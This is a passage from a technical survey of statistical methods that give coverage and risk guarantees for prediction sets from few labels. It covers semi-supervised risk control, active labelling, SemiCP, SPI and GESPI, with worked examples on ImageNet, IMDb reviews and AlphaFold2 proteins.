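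The stricter rule can make the model stop later. In a reading-comprehension test, the language model Vicuna-13B read 48% of each passage on average under the average-gap rule and 83% under the stricter one. The stricter rule also needs more labels, because only the examples on which the model has already stopped count towards the gap at an early timestep.

The user chooses the thresholds in two stages, each with half of the labelled data.

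1. Starting with the first timestep, the user picks the lowest threshold that keeps the observed gap at or below α among examples that have stopped so far. If none does, the model may not stop at that timestep. This gives a promising vector but no guarantee.
2. On the other half, the user first allows stopping only at the last timestep, then also at the one before, and so on. Each new vector must pass a test at every timestep where stopping is allowed. At the first failure the user keeps the last vector that passed.

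Testing at many timesteps doesn't require dividing δ among the tests. If a vector is unsafe, the gap is too large at some timestep, and the vector can pass only if the bound at that timestep fails. The order also leaves the earliest timesteps, which have the fewest examples, until the end. The pseudo-code in Einbinder and colleagues' appendix needs correcting because it adopts a new vector as soon as the vector passes one test. Ringel and colleagues wait until the vector has passed all the tests, as the proof requires.

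### Results with 300 and 4,000 labels

Einbinder and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model that labels about 93% of the reviews correctly. They calibrated this model and also used it to impute the missing labels. They had 50,000 unlabelled reviews and 16,000 for testing, and set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. They ran the experiment with 300 and with 4,000 labelled reviews, which left 150 and 2,000 for the second stage. The binary version used δ₁ = 0.001 and δ₂ = 0.009.

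With 300 labels, the central-limit version stopped earliest, though without a guarantee at this sample size. The binary version stopped earlier than the version using labels alone at most of the timesteps, and its results varied less. The general version with the WSR bound never stopped early. According to the formulas, when the estimated risk is zero, this bound can fall below 10% only with at least 141 stopped reviews, because the cap limits each bet to 1/3. Only 150 reviews were available, so nearly all of them would have had to stop before the last timestep without any sign of an error. With labels alone, 44 stopped reviews without an error are enough.

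With 4,000 labels, the binary version was no longer ahead. The WSR version beat labels alone and performed about as well as the central-limit version. All the methods controlled the accuracy gap at both sample sizes. As with ImageNet, Einbinder and colleagues show the stopping times and gaps only as plots.

### Why the binary version lost its lead

Adding two margins is part of the explanation, as it was on ImageNet. Clipping may be another part, though this is a deduction from the formulas and depends on how Phi-3-mini imputed the labels. Einbinder and colleagues say that the model supplied the labels, but not whether it read the full review to do so. If it did, the imputed label is the model's own answer based on the full text.

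The full-text answer then always counts as right in the imputed loss, so L̃ is 1 whenever the early answer differs from it. The true loss L is 1 only if the two answers differ and the full-text answer is right. L therefore never exceeds L̃, so the clipped difference (L − L̃)₊ is 0 for every review and the labelled reviews cannot correct the imputed loss. In effect, the binary version bounds how often the early and full-text answers disagree, and adds a margin because the user doesn't know in advance that the clipped difference is always 0.

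The disagreement rate is higher than the accuracy loss the user wants to limit. There are only two possible answers, so when the early and final answers differ, one of them must be right. Sometimes it is the early one, for instance when a review opens with clear praise and ends with an ironic remark that misleads the model. Such a case adds to the disagreement rate but not to the accuracy loss, and more labels don't remove the difference between the two measures.

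We can estimate how much this matters at a timestep when all the reviews have stopped. With 150 labelled reviews in the second stage, a vector can pass with labels alone if the observed gap is at most 4.0%, and it can pass the binary version if the disagreement rate is at most about 6.6%. The binary version therefore has the advantage unless disagreement exceeds the gap by more than about 2.6 percentage points. With 2,000 labelled reviews, the limits are about 8.4% and 9.4%, so an excess of just over 1 point cancels the advantage. The general version does not clip the difference, so it can subtract the cases in which the early answer was right.

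### The unlabelled reviews

The IMDb experiment may also break one of the method's assumptions. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* has 50,000 labelled reviews, all "highly polar", and TensorFlow lists another 50,000 in its unlabelled part. Einbinder and colleagues set aside 16,000 labelled reviews for testing and 4,000 for calibration, which left 30,000. They used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, so at least 20,000 must have come from the unlabelled part. Probably all of them did, since that part has exactly 50,000.

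The unlabelled part includes lukewarm reviews, which the labelled part leaves out, so the two samples come from different distributions, and the proofs don't cover this case. The mismatch probably makes the method more cautious, because early and full answers are likely to disagree more often on lukewarm reviews, which would raise the estimated risk and delay stopping. This could be another reason why the binary version lost its advantage. The mismatch also makes the good control of the gap in this experiment weaker evidence for the method than the ImageNet result, where random splitting ensured that both samples came from the same distribution.

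### Other models and losses

ResNet-50 and Phi-3-mini are well behind current models, which affects the size of the gain but not the guarantee. The ImageNet test with corrected labels suggests that a stronger imputing model would increase the gain. However, people who use stronger models may also want stricter limits, which require more labels. For a limit of 1% with δ = 0.1, the binary version needs at least 240 labelled examples even if every imputed label is correct, compared with 230 for labels alone.

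Both experiments also use losses that are only 0 or 1, for which the exact Clopper–Pearson bound can be computed from labels alone. Einbinder and colleagues designed the general version for any bounded loss, but they did not test it on a graded one, such as the fraction of objects in a photograph that a prediction set misses. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to graded losses, so the WSR version would be compared with a weaker labels-only bound and might be useful with fewer labels than in these experiments.

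## Other methods for guarantees with few labels

Semi-supervised risk control suits a user who has a small random sample of labels and many unlabelled examples from the same source. Researchers have also developed methods for users who can choose which examples to label or can generate synthetic ones. These methods differ in what happens when the extra information is poor. Earlier work on conformal prediction used labelled data from related tasks or pooled classes with similar errors, but Einbinder and colleagues point out that it did not use unlabelled data.

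### Choosing which examples to label

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, let the user choose which data points to label. They posted their paper in June 2024. Einbinder and colleagues posted theirs six months later and describe the two projects as independent and concurrent.

Examples arrive in a stream, such as scans from new patients, and the user decides each time whether to ask an expert for the label. The threshold changes as labels come in, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence:

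P(R(q̂_t) ≤ α at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user can therefore stop labelling as soon as the prediction sets are small enough. Ordinary RCPS doesn't allow this because its guarantee covers only one calibration. Someone who recalibrates after every new label and stops at a result they like has had many chances to fail.

The user labels each example with a chosen probability p, which can depend on the input. The example then contributes

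Z = L̂ + (A/p)(L − L̂),

where L̂ is a model's prediction of the loss, and A is 1 if the user obtains the label and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p makes up for the examples that the user skipped, so the correction from an example with a labelling probability of 0.2 counts five times. The expected value of Z is the true risk, however bad the predictions are. Xu and colleagues use Z in a betting game like the one behind the WSR bound, with α as the candidate value. A threshold counts as safe once the gambler's capital reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality covers every round of the game, so the guarantee holds at every time step.

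Xu and colleagues show that, with ideal loss predictions, the probability p of labelling an input should be proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given that input. If a prediction set has a 50% chance of missing the true label, the user should label that image about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. They tested this method on ImageNet with a risk limit of 10%, a failure probability of 5% and a budget for labelling 30% of the images. For the same number of labels, the method gave smaller sets than labelling every image or a random 30%.

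The two methods also compute the predicted loss differently. Einbinder and colleagues impute only the classifier's top label, so on ImageNet their imputed loss was 0 for every non-empty set. Xu and colleagues use all the class probabilities, so a set containing 90% of the total probability has a predicted loss of 0.1. The general version of semi-supervised risk control could use the same prediction, since it allows any bounded imputed loss, and it would then no longer depend on empty sets. The binary version uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires counts of errors, so it could not use this prediction.

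Xu and colleagues assume that the risk falls as the sets grow. Einbinder and colleagues suggest investigating whether their approach could remove this assumption. The proof of Theorem 1 appears to work unchanged without it, as long as the user fixes the order of the grid in advance.

Einbinder and colleagues also write that active labelling would not help in their setting, where the labels are already fixed. This is true if every example in the stream has a label, because L̂ then cancels out of Z. But if each example had the same known chance of being labelled, the user could set p to that chance, and the average of Z would be much like the prediction-powered estimate.

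*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adopts a similar guarantee for a growing calibration set. It also aims for the risk to approach α from below as data accumulate, so that the user doesn't stay too cautious forever.

### Estimating the missing scores

In *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of data as Einbinder and colleagues but aim for the average-case guarantee of conformal prediction. Their method, SemiCP, estimates the score that each unlabelled example would have if its true label were known.

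The user first computes the score of the model's top label ŷ, which is usually too low. To correct it, the user finds the labelled example x_j whose top label has the most similar score, and adds the error observed there:

estimated score = s(x, ŷ) + s(x_j, y_j) − s(x_j, ŷ_j).

The user then pools the true and estimated scores and computes the threshold from all of them. SemiCP applies each of the model's mistakes only to unlabelled examples that resemble the labelled example where it occurred, whereas the rectifier averages the mistakes over the whole labelled sample.

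Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α if the estimated scores have the same distribution as the true ones, and that the two distributions converge as the number of labelled examples grows. Neither result guarantees coverage with a small labelled sample, which is the case the method is meant for. With ten labelled images, thousands of estimated scores share the same ten corrections, and more unlabelled data can't make those corrections more reliable. A classifier that is right 81% of the time, as ResNet-50 is on ImageNet, will get all ten right in about 12% of samples. Every correction is then zero, and SemiCP becomes the naive pooling that fell short of the target in Einbinder and colleagues' experiment.

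The average results are nevertheless good. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, Zhou and colleagues used ten labelled images and repeated the test 1,000 times. SemiCP reduced the average distance between actual and target coverage from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1, and the average set size from 1.6 labels to 1.27. On ImageNet, with 50 labelled images, 20,000 unlabelled images and ten classifiers, the distance fell from 3.3 points to 2.1. This measure treats coverage above and below the target alike, so it doesn't show how often coverage is too low.

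Zhou and colleagues call SemiCP, posted in May 2025, the first method to use unlabelled data to make conformal prediction more stable and efficient. Five months earlier, Einbinder and colleagues had used unlabelled images to build prediction sets with a stronger guarantee. Zhou and colleagues cite that work as an application of PPI to risk control, so their claim depends on treating risk control as a separate subject. Even then the claim is doubtful, because *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) lists a 2023 method by Seedat and colleagues that uses unlabelled data to train part of a conformal predictor. SemiCP may still be the first to add estimated scores to the calibration step.

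### Synthetic examples

Romano's group later developed two methods that don't need unlabelled data from the target distribution. The user instead supplies a large set of labelled examples from any source, such as images generated for a specified class or real data from another population. The methods treat all these examples as synthetic.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, SPI, for conformal prediction. SPI compares real and synthetic scores by rank.

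1. The user sorts the synthetic scores. For each possible rank among the real scores, the user calculates a window of synthetic scores where a real score of that rank would fall with probability at least 1 − β if the two distributions were the same.
2. For a new input, the user takes the score of a candidate label, finds its rank among the real scores and maps it to a synthetic score in the matching window. A score inside the window goes to the nearest synthetic score at or below it, and a score outside goes to the edge.
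3. The label enters the prediction set if the mapped score is no higher than the usual conformal threshold for the synthetic data.

Bashari and colleagues show that these steps reduce to a simple rule. The user calculates the threshold from the synthetic scores and, if it lies outside a range set by two of the real scores, moves it to the nearer end of that range. The range limits how wrong the threshold can be.

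Suppose the user has 15 real examples and 1,000 synthetic ones, wants 95% coverage and sets β = 0.1. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 examples for this target, so with 15 it returns every label. With SPI, the lower end of the range is the fourteenth of the 15 sorted real scores, and there is no upper end. If the synthetic scores are far too low, SPI uses that fourteenth score, and average coverage is at least 14/16, or 87.5%. If they are far too high, the sets may contain every label, as they would without synthetic data. A larger β narrows the windows and can raise the minimum coverage, which is 15/16, or about 94%, at β = 0.4.

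When the real and synthetic scores have similar distributions, coverage is close to the target. The worst-case bound doesn't depend on this similarity, although Min and colleagues write that the guarantees do. The bound holds even if the user chooses the synthetic examples after looking at the real calibration data, for instance by keeping the ones that look most realistic. With PPI, by contrast, fitting the imputing model to the calibration labels would invalidate the guarantee.

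### Three runs of the same method

SPI works only for conformal prediction. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to other statistical procedures with a method called GESPI. The user runs an existing procedure three times:

- on the real data with error limit α,
- on the real data with a looser limit α + ε,
- on the real and synthetic data together with limit α.

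For prediction sets, the user combines the results as

C_GESPI(x) = C_real,α(x) ∩ [C_pooled,α(x) ∪ C_real,α+ε(x)].

If a single threshold determines each set, this method also works by limiting a threshold. The user takes the pooled threshold, raises it if it is below the real-data threshold for α + ε, and lowers it if it is above the real-data threshold for α. The final set always contains the set for α + ε, so its expected loss is at most α + ε for any synthetic data. It also never contains a label that the real data alone would exclude at limit α. The argument requires a bounded loss that doesn't rise as the sets grow.

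Bashari and colleagues suggest choosing ε as a fraction of α, such as 0.2α or 0.5α. They describe ε as what a user must give up for the chance to benefit from synthetic data, and prove that some relaxation of the limit is necessary.

One experiment with GESPI used 15 real photographs and 1,000 images from the generator FLUX for each of 30 ImageNet classes, with α = 5% and ε = 2%. Fifteen photographs are too few for a 5% limit but enough for 7%, where the threshold is the largest of the 15 real scores. That threshold varied a lot from sample to sample, and for magpies its coverage fell as low as 60% in some splits. GESPI's coverage stayed close to 95% and varied much less. It is hard to judge by eye which synthetic images will help. The generated Siberian huskies looked convincing, but calibrating on them alone gave only 60% coverage.

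Another experiment used AlphaFold2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. The goal was to withhold the predicted positions of unreliable residues so that, on average, at most 5% of a protein's residues were both reported and wrong by more than 3 ångströms. Bashari and colleagues had ten proteins with known structures for calibration. For synthetic data, they used the structures AlphaFold predicted for up to 1,000 related sequences, and derived the errors from the model's own error estimates.

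With the real data alone, the user withheld every residue of the protein T1029. With GESPI and ε = 5%, the share withheld fell to 85.6%, and about 7% of the residues were reported with a large error, which is above the original 5% limit but below the relaxed 10% limit. The guarantee concerns an average over proteins, so one protein's figure can't confirm or refute it.

Ten proteins were too few because of the term B/(n+1) in the formula for conformal risk control. Bashari and colleagues assumed that at most half of any protein's residues would have large errors, which sets the maximum loss B to 0.5. With ten proteins, the term is about 4.5%, so the average loss on them could be at most 0.5% under the 5% limit. Under a 10% limit, it could be as high as 6%.

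### What the user pays for

Semi-supervised risk control keeps the risk limit at α only if the unlabelled examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Even then, poor imputed labels can make the prediction sets larger than they would be with labels alone. GESPI works with any synthetic data and never gives larger sets than its base method, but the error may rise to α + ε.

GESPI can avoid larger sets partly because it allows more error. Unlike the rectifier, which estimates the bias in imputed labels, GESPI doesn't estimate the bias in the synthetic data. If the synthetic examples are much too easy, the pooled threshold is too low and the user gets the real-data threshold for α + ε. The user could have obtained the same smaller sets without any synthetic data by accepting α + ε as the error limit.

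The guarantees for prediction sets in GESPI are also averages over calibration samples. A user who wants a high-probability guarantee could count each unsafe threshold as an error and apply GESPI to the failure probability δ. This fits the general theory when the risk is monotone, though Bashari and colleagues don't test it. In the earlier example with 130 labels, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, if the user accepts a failure probability of up to 0.2, a threshold could pass with at most 15 errors in 130, or 11.5%, however good the synthetic data are. The binary version of semi-supervised risk control also allows an error rate of 11.5% when the sets miss 10% of the imputed labels, and it keeps the failure probability at 0.1.

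| Method | Extra information | Guarantee | If the information is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised risk control | Unlabelled examples from the same distribution, with imputed labels | Risk at most α with probability 1 − δ | Bad labels can enlarge the sets; a different distribution removes the guarantee |
| Active labelling | A stream of examples and a choice of which to label | Risk at most α at all times with probability 1 − δ, for monotone risks | Bad predictions slow progress but don't affect the guarantee |
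| SemiCP | Unlabelled examples from the same distribution | Average coverage of 1 − α as the labelled sample grows | Coverage can fall below the target, with no stated minimum |
| SPI | Synthetic labelled examples | Average coverage near 1 − α if the scores are similar | Coverage stays above a minimum that the user can calculate in advance |
| GESPI | Synthetic labelled examples | Expected loss at most α + ε, for monotone losses | Error can rise to α + ε, but the sets are never larger than with real data alone |

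### Criticism and alternatives in 2026

Later researchers mostly cite Einbinder and colleagues briefly, as an example of PPI applied to risk control. The main experiments on SemiCP and GESPI don't include Einbinder and colleagues' method, so they don't show which method would give smaller prediction sets on the same data.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, write that PPI helps mainly when there are many unlabelled examples and the model is fairly accurate. The variance formula supports this. With the best weight λ, PPI reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the true and predicted values, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples. With 15 labelled and 30 unlabelled examples, the reduction is 6% if the correlation is 0.3 and about 33% if it is 0.7. At a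 correlation of 0.3, the reduction can't exceed 9%, however many unlabelled examples there are.

Tenzer and colleagues propose a different way to use predictions, for testing whether an outcome has become more common. One of their examples is whether a new language model answers more questions correctly than an old one. At each step, the user trains a model on a small labelled batch and predicts the labels of an unlabelled batch. The user then repeats this on M simulated datasets in which nothing has changed. A score K is high when many predictions are positive, and the user multiplies the gambler's capital by

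(M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M),

where K₀ comes from the real data. If nothing has changed, the real dataset is interchangeable with the simulated ones and the expected multiplier is 1, however inaccurate the predictions are.

In simulations by Tenzer and colleagues, the test added the most power when the correlation was only 0.3. However, it requires stronger assumptions than PPI. For example, a language model that supplies cheap annotations as a judge must be equally accurate on both models' answers. The user must also be able to simulate data from the old situation. In their main experiments, Tenzer and colleagues compared the test with likelihood-ratio tests and a PPI-based test, but not with semi-supervised risk control.

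Min and colleagues study how much the size of prediction sets varies from one calibration sample to another. The problem is worse for localised methods, which adapt the sets to each input and so rely on the few calibration examples near it. Their motivating example is a hospital with many labels for low-risk patients but few for high-risk ones. They use the low-risk data to learn how scores depend on the input, apply this to unlabelled high-risk patients, and adjust the result towards the few high-risk labels. A tuning parameter controls the adjustment. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary conformal threshold, while higher values make the result more stable but more dependent on the two groups being alike.

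They object that a PPI-style correction of the score distribution gives no strict coverage guarantee in general and doesn't always reduce variance. The coverage objection applies to methods that take a threshold directly from the corrected estimate. Except in their central-limit version, Einbinder and colleagues avoid it by calculating an upper confidence bound. The variance objection also applies to their method, as the covariance condition shows.

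Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, use PPI to learn a threshold that varies with the input. They do this because a method with 90% coverage overall can still have low coverage on difficult inputs and make up for it on easy ones. They learn the threshold from a few trusted labels and many synthetic ones, with a PPI correction, and then use a separate set of trusted labels to shift the whole threshold function up or down by one constant. This shift guarantees average coverage even if the synthetic labels are useless, and it cancels any error in the learned threshold that is the same for all inputs.

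The user has to divide the trusted labels between the two steps, which leaves few for each when labels are scarce. The synthetic labels still made coverage more even across inputs and the prediction sets smaller on eight regression datasets. Chen and Li found similar gains in a study of human ratings, where general-purpose language models supplied the synthetic labels.
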